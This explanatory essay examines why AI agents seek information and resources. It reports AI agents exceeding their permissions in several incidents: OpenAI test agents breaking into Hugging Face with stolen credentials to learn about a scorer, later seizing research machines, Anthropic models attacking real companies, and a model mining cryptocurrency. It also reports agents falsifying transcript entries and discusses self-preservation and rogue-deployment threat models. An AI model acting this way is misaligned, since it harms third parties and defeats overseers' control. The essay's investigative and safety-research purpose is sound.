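Wanting a higher score doesn't explain everything the agents did, because some deliberately risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. Most of these had little to lose, since they had little budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. But one still had a very large budget and gave in after other agents urged it to sacrifice its run. Cooperation like this can greatly increase how much information agents seek. An agent working alone has no reason to keep searching once it has what it needs for its own task, but one that also searches for a thousand others may always find something worth taking.

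### The agents that declined

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined the attack, so at most 53 stayed out, and some of those may just have been busy with other work.

One agent clearly refused. It noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. Another kept using credentials it had no right to, but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third had gained access to someone's email account and considered writing to the owner of a dataset. It asked the other agents for permission, and one vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person. That same agent had found the stolen credentials and the original way into Hugging Face's servers.

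The agents recognized the harm. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, then went ahead anyway. One justified this by saying that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Most of the agents didn't give other people's losses enough weight to change what they did.

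### How far to trust these findings

METR's team could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of their data came from 7 July or later. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The team couldn't question this model because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the team's report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

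The analysis is a bigger worry, because the AI agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind the other 5% of the attackers. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that it sometimes misled the investigators on purpose. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, though every case METR found was a small and obvious test. METR didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail.

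The exact numbers in the table are therefore not very reliable, but the general finding is more reliable. Most of the agents' activity on the message board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack was about fooling the scorer or hiding that they had cheated, so it is unlikely that the same agents then attacked Hugging Face for an unrelated reason.

### The events of 19 July

A week later, agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI reports that agents in one test gained full control of a machine and moved from there to others. In a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The agents obtained credentials for several internal systems and may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised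 an alert that day, and OpenAI investigated and discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

METR's investigation didn't cover these events, so there is less evidence about motive. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of five agents that built on other agents' work to change an evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. These agents also seem to have been interested in how the test was scored.

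The leftover keys also show that people don't always benefit from information being non-rival. Any number of agents can use a stolen key at once, and it still works after the agent that took it has stopped running. If only one agent could have used what was stolen, the first theft would have helped only the agent that committed it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. By the end of July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. It counted these as three incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026. It also searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

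All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
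- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it tried to abort its task and couldn't.

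Mythos 5's search for a secret also led it to seek money, which nobody had asked it to do. It needed an account to publish the package, the account required an email address, and the first email services it tried required a phone number. It therefore tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email service and continued. It seems to have stopped seeking money once it no longer needed any.

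Anthropic had told each of these models to get the information it sought, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for information about the scorer without being told to. Anthropic's incidents are therefore weaker evidence that models choose to gather information, but they reveal more about how models treat information that could stop them.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to copies of the model without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that it was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it usually attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points it had reasoned that its next step would work whether or not the system was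 real.

That last remark fits the value-of-information formula, in which a fact that can't change an agent's choice has no value. A model whose only goal is to retrieve the flag has no reason to check whether the target is real. It would have a strong reason to check if it also aimed to avoid harming strangers. The research model did spend a long time testing whether the internet was real, although it misread the results at first. When Anthropic reran that incident, the model usually kept attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

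In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By September it had changed its view, concluding that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

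### How often models do this

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate was much higher when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation. There, that model took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet.

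In most of the 141,006 runs, the model probably wasn't both stuck on its task and able to get into someone else's system, so the low figure is little evidence of what a model does in that situation. The high figures come from situations that Anthropic built to be tempting, and they don't show how often such situations arise.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that being stuck strongly affects whether agents turn to the message board. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Agents discussed an unsolved task about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the message board. This is a concern for the harmlessness claim, because more reasoning gave these agents more opportunities to look for a way around their limits.

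Instructions also affect how often models break into systems outside their task. OpenAI built a test that measures this behavior during ExploitGym. In early experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. This suggests the tendency isn't very hard to suppress, at least in these models.

All of these tests start from a hacking exercise. They measure how readily a model oversteps its limits to finish an assigned task. They don't test whether models with many different goals would all start gathering information or computing power.

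### Agents that took computing power

The clearest case of an agent taking computing power involves ROME, a language model built to write code and use software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during training, ROME opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the chips to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the developers at first suspected an outside attacker or a mistake in their settings before tracing it to the model.

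The developers call this an instrumental side effect of training, but they don't report what goal the mining served. Cryptocurrency wouldn't have raised the model's score on a coding task, and they don't describe any attempt to spend it. The model might have been collecting resources for later use, or repeating something from the text it had learned from, which would include plenty about mining on other people's machines. It wasn't improving itself, since the mining took chips away from its own training. *Let It Flow* reports that the violations recurred across several runs but doesn't count them, so there is no way to estimate how common they were.

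The agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained control of a computer that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company. They used it mostly for its connection rather than its processing power, to reach the internet and launch parts of the attack. On 4 July, before the attack, agents in an earlier run of the test had crashed the system that OpenAI's agents used to install software by using it too heavily. Like the crawlers that burden Wikipedia's servers, these agents left less capacity for everyone else as they collected information.

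METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents from several companies clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to conceal something. These counts don't show how often agents do this, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and companies may not have noticed or reported others. METR also grades the cases by how far the agents went and how much they hid, not by what they were trying to get.

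METR collected these cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a broader assessment of whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that they plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal one, but keeping it going against a serious effort to shut it down appeared to be well beyond them. In an introduction to an interview about the assessment, Wiblin gives more computing power as an example of what such agents might want, but this is a guess about motive, not an observed incident.

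### Three explanations

One explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same subgoals. Information about the scorer, other people's credentials and better internet access would help with almost any ExploitGym task, and agents with different tasks went after all of them. But these agents were all trying to pass the same test. They also ran on just two models and shared their ideas, so their similar behavior is closer to one observation than to 700. Anthropic's models had no contact with them, and Mythos 5's search for money is a good example of a subgoal nobody assigned, but Mythos 5 was also trying to pass a hacking test.

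Another explanation is that training rewarded this behaviour, and OpenAI has direct evidence for it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It found a way to copy the original and earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the machine to change the time, and training rewarded that too. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. As early as May, agents in training were leaving notes asking each other for files they needed for their tasks but couldn't reach.

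The evidence about Anthropic's models is weaker. Anthropic found examples of the same biased reasoning during training, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and the company couldn't identify a single cause.

The third explanation is that the tests were faulty. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. Anthropic's models had an internet connection that they had been told didn't exist, and nobody had told them which systems were off limits. These faults explain why the break-ins happened when they did, but not why some models behaved much worse than others. Mythos 5 did serious harm more than twice as often as its successors in the same simulated exercise.

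The three explanations are compatible, and it probably takes all of them to explain the Hugging Face case. Training had taught the agents to persist and to look for unintended ways to get a high score, and because the task was impossible, those were the only ways left. The agents then looked for the information they expected to help them most, as a theory of useful subgoals would predict. On this account, agents with a different final goal would have looked for different information, but they would not necessarily have shown its owners more respect.

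### What evidence would separate them

METR has proposed ways to investigate such cases more thoroughly, including running the same models again in similar situations, searching their training data for similar behaviour, and removing parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

Investigators could retrain a model without the episodes that rewarded probing. If it stopped breaking into systems, training was the main cause. If it still broke in whenever that would help, the motive would seem to come from the model's reasoning about its goal. An easier experiment would be to tell the agents truthfully how the scorer works. Agents that want the information only to pass should then leave Hugging Face alone, while agents that have learned a habit of probing would keep probing. Replacing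 the impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones would show how much of the behaviour depends on the agents being stuck.

None of these experiments would test instrumental convergence itself. To do that, investigators would have to give agents unrelated goals, such as organising a conference, designing a battery or proving a theorem. They would then have to keep the agents from communicating and count how many took information or computing power that nobody had given them. A high count would be much stronger evidence for instrumental convergence than results from any number of agents taking the same hacking test.

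For now, outsiders can't run any of this on the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI doesn't give them access to it. Anthropic has been more open about its incidents. It published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study and agreed to a METR investigation of at least eight weeks that would include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

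## Would an AI that wanted only knowledge leave people alone?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find information that would help them pass a test, so they wanted knowledge as a means to an end. Knowledge can also be a final goal. The LessWrong post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* gives the example of a child who studies dinosaurs out of love for them. An AI with this goal would want chips, money and power only as far as they helped it learn. Elon Musk thinks such an AI would probably be good for people. Mathematical work on such agents gives his view little support, because the agents have reasons to protect themselves and to study people but no reason to treat people well.

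### What a knowledge-seeking agent maximises

Agents that seek rewards depend on somebody to decide what earns a reward. Laurent Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no such teacher, because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, express the goal in one line:

u(h) = −ρ(h)

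Here u is the agent's payoff and h is everything it has done and seen. The agent treats each possible world as a computer program and gives it a weight in advance. The total weight of the worlds that still fit what it has seen is ρ(h). The agent does best by making ρ(h) as small as it can by some distant date, which means ruling out as many worlds as possible.

Suppose there are four possible worlds, each with a weight of 0.25. An experiment that has the same result in all four worlds rules none of them out, so the remaining weight is 1. An experiment that separates one world from the other three leaves 0.75 three times out of four and 0.25 otherwise, or 0.625 on average. An experiment with a different result in each world always leaves 0.25, so the agent chooses that one.

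This goal goes wrong when the world contains true randomness. If every possible world is a program that fixes each coin toss in advance, then each toss rules out all the programs that predicted the other side. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely results, so watching them cuts the total weight of the remaining programs about a thousandfold. By this measure the agent has learned a lot, and it could go on watching coins forever.

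Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by letting the possible worlds include chance and by rewarding the agent for changes in its beliefs. The standard measure of such a change is:

information gain = Σ w_after × log₂(w_after / w_before)

The sum runs over all possible worlds, and w is the probability the agent gives to each one before and after an observation. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, a toss changes none of these probabilities, so each ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent gains nothing. Noise therefore doesn't count as information, because the agent learns nothing from it about how the world works. If the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, the first toss gives the agent 0.31 bits on average, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. After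 ten heads in a row, the agent is nearly sure that the coin has two heads, and another toss gives it only about 0.005 bits.

### Traps for the agent and harm to people

Orseau and his co-authors also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because a trap would limit what it could learn. Suppose one door offers 1 bit of information and then locks the agent in an empty room forever, while another offers 0.1 bits a day for 100 days. An agent that counts all 100 days takes the second door because it provides 10 bits instead of 1. The agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes, so it doesn't have to enter a trap to learn what would happen there. But it can avoid only the traps it has some reason to expect.

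But a trap, in this sense, is a situation in which the agent can't learn any more, whether or not it is bad for people. An experiment that poisons a town's water is not a trap if the agent can continue its research afterwards. Being switched off is a trap because it ends the agent's learning, although people may need to switch the agent off for their own safety. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent tries to survive if its surroundings can alter its code. Self-preservation is therefore a useful subgoal even for an agent that cares only about learning.

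Ring and Orseau were attracted to this design because the agent would stay interested in the real world, but that interest also brings it into contact with people. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what it sees with anything it likes. An agent that seeks rewards would make the box show the maximum reward. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly would make the box show something predictable. The knowledge seeker wouldn't keep using the box, because it can't learn much from a display that it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau, whose arguments are partly informal, suggest that it may therefore be the best design for a general AI. Its interest would extend to every part of the real world, including people's private lives.

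A knowledge seeker could run short of things to learn. If its initial uncertainty is finite, so is the total it can expect to learn, and each discovery leaves less for later. It might still do harm, because, like the agent that never stops counting its paperclips, it has no other goal that could give it a reason to stop before the last fraction of a bit.

### Why trying everything ends badly

Agents that seek rewards also have to explore, since they can't pursue a reward they don't know about. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that one common standard for such agents, asymptotic optimality, requires so much exploration that the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

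The standard is asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its prospects eventually get arbitrarily close to the best available from its current situation. Past mistakes don't count against the agent, so an agent at the bottom of a pit meets the standard if it does as well as any agent could down there.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real world, that the agent has no way to secure nearly the maximum reward forever, where rewards range from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". Under it, with probability 1, any given event either happens or permanently goes out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world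 would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer harm itself. They give the example of psychiatric hospitals, where staff worry that patients could harm themselves with pens.

The proof begins by showing that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every action forever. Suppose that an agent tries some action 50 times and then never again. Now imagine a second world that is identical except that a 51st attempt would bring maximum rewards forever. Because the two worlds differ only after that attempt, the agent sees the same things in both and never makes the attempt in either. It therefore misses the maximum rewards in the second world and is not asymptotically optimal there, but the standard requires it to be asymptotically optimal in every computable world.

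Some of those things are dangerous. If an attempt destroys the agent with probability of at least ε, the chance that it survives n attempts is at most:

(1 − ε)^n

At ε = 1%, this is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

Cohen and colleagues focus on the danger to the agent, but they point out that the theorem covers any event, including harm to people. An agent that kept getting chances to black out a continent's power grid would eventually do it, even if it had no wish to harm anyone and thought this was very unlikely to earn a reward. People could prevent a particular disaster only by permanently keeping it out of the agent's reach, so they would need to know in advance which disasters to prevent.

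The theorem concerns an unlimited future and a guarantee that covers every computable world, however far-fetched. No company needs an AI to meet that standard, so the theorem should not be read as a forecast for real AI systems. Its practical value is as a warning to designers not to ask for an agent that never misses an opportunity. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though he realised he might be missing something wonderful.

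This result is compatible with the earlier one about traps. The agent of Orseau and his co-authors can leave a question open forever if answering it would end its learning, while an asymptotically optimal agent can't leave any question open. The difference may be how far ahead the agent looks. Cohen and colleagues discuss BayesExp, an agent that normally seeks rewards but sometimes explores in bursts, as a knowledge seeker would. The theorem applies to BayesExp, probably because in each burst the agent considers only what it will learn during that burst.

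### Stopping, or asking a mentor

An agent doesn't have to explore forever. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward, so it may stop exploring if further exploration isn't worth the risk.

Cohen and colleagues give a simple example of why. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the moment never comes. Rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay. At the start, trying the second button once and going back to the first if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. If the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will never give a reward has risen to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never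 presses it again.

Stopping early makes this agent less dangerous than one that tries everything. But it stops because it no longer expects to gain enough from exploring. If the second button harmed a stranger each time, the agent would make the same calculation and the same early attempts. It would keep trying for longer if the possible prize were larger or if it thought a prize was more likely.

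Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person. Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the world and the mentor's behavior if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it uses what it knows to get rewards. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. In a small simulated world with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

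The mentor doesn't have to be an expert but must be someone who wouldn't cause the disaster in question. This suits the harms an agent might do in order to learn, since a considerate mentor wouldn't read a stranger's medical file. But the guarantee is about Mentee's rewards, and Mentee chooses its own actions whenever it isn't exploring. It could still do something harmful that the mentor never did if it came to believe that this would increase its reward. Alternatively, the mentor could veto dangerous actions as they come up. Cohen and colleagues think this is better when it works, but that a mentor may fail to recognise a complex plan as dangerous.

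### Whether a curious AI would keep people around

Musk argues less formally that a curious AI would find people interesting. According to Fortune, he said in 2023 that he doubted that all the other planets, moons and asteroids together were as interesting as humanity. He gave his fullest recent statement in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He still described the mission of his company xAI as understanding the universe, and added that this means spreading intelligence and consciousness. He argued that eliminating humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots, and that the AI would lose the information humanity contains and the chance to see how humanity develops.

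Musk has become less reassuring about control. He told Patel that people won't be in charge of something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that his theory is a matter of probabilities. Landymore (2026), citing The Information, reports in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that Musk told employees in August that uncontrollable AI is inevitable, so SpaceX's AI division has to build it before other companies do. Landymore objects that if nobody can control the AI, it hardly matters who builds it first. It could matter if the AI kept the goal its builder chose even after people lost control of it, but then the outcome would depend on whether curiosity is a good goal.

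The strongest part of Musk's case is that an AI that could harvest the Sun's light would give up less than a billionth of it by sparing the Earth. If what the AI could learn were proportional to the energy it used, people would be worth keeping if they supplied only about a billionth of its knowledge, which they might well do.

But the AI could use the Earth for something else, and Patel asked why it wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn people into. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot are less interesting than people. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, and adds that leaving people alone is unlikely to be the best way to make the universe as interesting as possible. Musk could correctly reply that only humanity can show how humanity develops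 when left alone, but an AI that values all information equally has no special reason to want this piece of it.

An AI that wanted to know about people wouldn't need to study all of them. A random sample of about 10,000 is enough to estimate the share of a population with almost any trait to within one percentage point, whether the population is one million or eight billion. Studying more people would still reveal things like rare diseases and unusual talents, but each person would add less than the one before.

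### How it would treat the people it kept

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to Musk in 2023 that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely ends well for the flies. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable for comparison. It might also lose interest, like the scientists Alexander mentions who built colonies of happy, healthy rats, learned what they wanted to know, and went back to less pleasant experiments.

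The information-gain formula supports this worry, because experiments can answer questions that observation can't. For example, no free society deliberately raises children without language, so even a perfect observer of free societies might never learn how such children would turn out. An AI could find out by running the experiment, and if it valued only information, the harm to the children wouldn't count against doing so.

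Alexander also suggests that an AI might study a few thousand people closely, work out the general principles and then run simulations that use few resources. This is plausible for a real AI, which could learn from a simulation what it hadn't had time to calculate. It doesn't apply to the idealised knowledge seeker, which has unlimited time to think and already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. It would learn nothing new from a simulation, so it would need to keep real people alive, but only while it still had questions about them.

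Alexander also worries that an AI that likes complexity might replace people with random noise, which is more complex. Orseau's first agent has roughly this flaw, but his later one doesn't. Someone who could specify an AI's curiosity exactly could therefore avoid this particular disaster.

Exact specification also matters because Musk's phrase "understand the universe" could mean either becoming free of uncertainty or continuing to learn. Alexander imagines an AI that empties the solar system so that it can be certain of every fact about it. Similarly, Mowshowitz notes that the easiest answer to where humanity will go is "nowhere". An AI that wanted to be free of uncertainty, like the agent that makes its delusion box show something predictable, would have a reason to empty the solar system. An AI that wanted to keep learning would have a reason not to, since it could learn little from an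 empty one.

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even an AI that really did care about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient means of discovering truths. This is hard to dispute for mathematics and physics, since the land and energy that support people could support computers and instruments instead. It is less clear for truths about people, because only free people can show how free people behave. But the need to study them would protect only as many people as the research required, and only until it was finished. Their conclusion also depends on the AI being able to take what it wants without people's cooperation.

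### Whether anyone could build one

These arguments depend on the assumption that developers can give an AI a goal they choose. Astral Codex Ten questions this because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that explored jungles and distant moons during testing might be curious in a good way, or it might be curious only about things that already exist and forbid people from having children.

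Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2025 episode in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after it was instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The episode is good evidence that xAI couldn't predict what its instructions would do, but it isn't evidence about how a truth-seeking AI would treat people, since Grok plainly wasn't seeking truth when it made those accusations.

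Musk expects much of an AI's training to come from testing its ideas against reality, because an AI that deludes itself about physics will design rockets that explode. Patel objected that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also had excellent physicists. Musk replied that those physicists were stuck in systems they couldn't escape. That may excuse some of them, but it doesn't answer Patel's objection, because a designer can understand physics well enough to build a working rocket without caring whom it harms.

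Alexander's most practical objection is that mistakes would be harder to correct if curiosity were an AI's final goal. People who built an AI to follow orders could tell it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it began to dissect someone. An AI whose final goal was curiosity would have no built-in reason to obey the order to stop.

### Knowing without seeking

Another approach is to build an AI that knows a great deal but doesn't try to find anything out. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed one, called Scientist AI, in 2025. LawZero, the nonprofit developing it, starts from the idea that an AI can understand the world without preferring that it turn out a particular way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how this is supposed to work.

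Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and may pick up human aims such as self-preservation in the process. The first step in building Scientist AI would be to prepare training data that separates facts from claims. If a website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards because it is flat, the data would record only that the website stated this, leaving open whether it is true. The system would then have to explain why people make the claims they do, and a claim's truth is just one possible explanation.

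The core of the system is a predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true given a fixed set of data. For harder questions, another component proposes intermediate statements that people can read, like the steps of an argument, and the predictor estimates the probability of each.

The most important rule is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Suppose a forecast of a petrol shortage makes drivers fill their tanks, which causes the shortage. If developers rewarded a system when its published forecasts came true, it could learn to make forecasts that cause what they predict. The predictor gets no such reward. Its developers may add the shortage to a later version's training data, but only as another event to explain.

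A guardrail then checks each answer before anyone sees it. It uses the predictor to compare the chance of particular harms if the system answers with the chance if it doesn't. For example, an answer might raise the chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The guardrail withholds the answer if that tenfold increase is over the limit.

The design removes an agent's usual reason to gather information. An open question gives a knowledge seeker a reason to run an experiment or open a file, while the predictor only reports that it is unsure. Training the predictor still takes chips and electricity, and somebody still has to collect the data and decide whose words to include.

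### How strong the safety argument is

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm in spite of the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They group all possible predictors by their performance on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of 100 million, the limit is 10%, which is too high to be reassuring.

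They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. If a disaster needed 30 separate false assurances of safety, and each had an independent 50% chance, only about one predictor in a billion would give all 30. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. Both expectations are plausible, but the theorem assumes them, and treating the errors as independent may be too optimistic. Neural networks learn general patterns, so a single mistake, such as classing a group of dangerous chemicals as harmless, could produce all 30 errors.

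The argument also judges safety by the best conclusions the data allow, which may differ from the truth. If the data contain no sign of a danger, an honest predictor will miss it, and so will the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. They also leave out harm from isolated honest mistakes and from people who misuse a predictor that works as intended. Such misuse is a serious privacy concern, because a predictor that is good at explaining who wrote what, and why, would also be good at identifying anonymous authors. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is one reason LawZero has a board to oversee its work.

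Another objection is that some forecasts make themselves true. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If the system predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there and the bank will survive. Either forecast would be accurate, so an honest system could give either one. Bengio and colleagues assign this choice to separate code that follows explicit rules people can inspect. That seems better than leaving it to a neural network, but whoever writes the rules then decides whether the bank fails.

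There has been more progress on the theory than on a working system. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*, and the formal safety argument followed in July 2026. The argument lists requirements for sorting facts from claims but includes no finished method for doing it. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the experiments to test the assumptions are still proposals. LawZero would also have to train the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people.

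That makes it harder to catch up with companies that are far ahead. 80,000 Hours summarised critics' views for an interview with Bengio in April 2026. The critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice, and worry that it will arrive too late because leading models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Part of LawZero's answer to the worry about timing is that Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would then have to judge the plans of agents that may be more capable than it is, though it wouldn't have to be able to do everything they do.

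LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI for research, which often requires new experiments. Bengio and colleagues would let separate code take whatever actions a system needs. Suppose this code repeatedly used the predictor to choose the experiment it would learn most from, ran that experiment, and added the result to the data for the next round of training. The whole system would then seek knowledge much as Orseau's agent does, except that it would have a guardrail to block experiments predicted to hurt people. But the guardrail checks only for harms that its designers have specified, so it would block the opening of private files only if they had included that as a harm.
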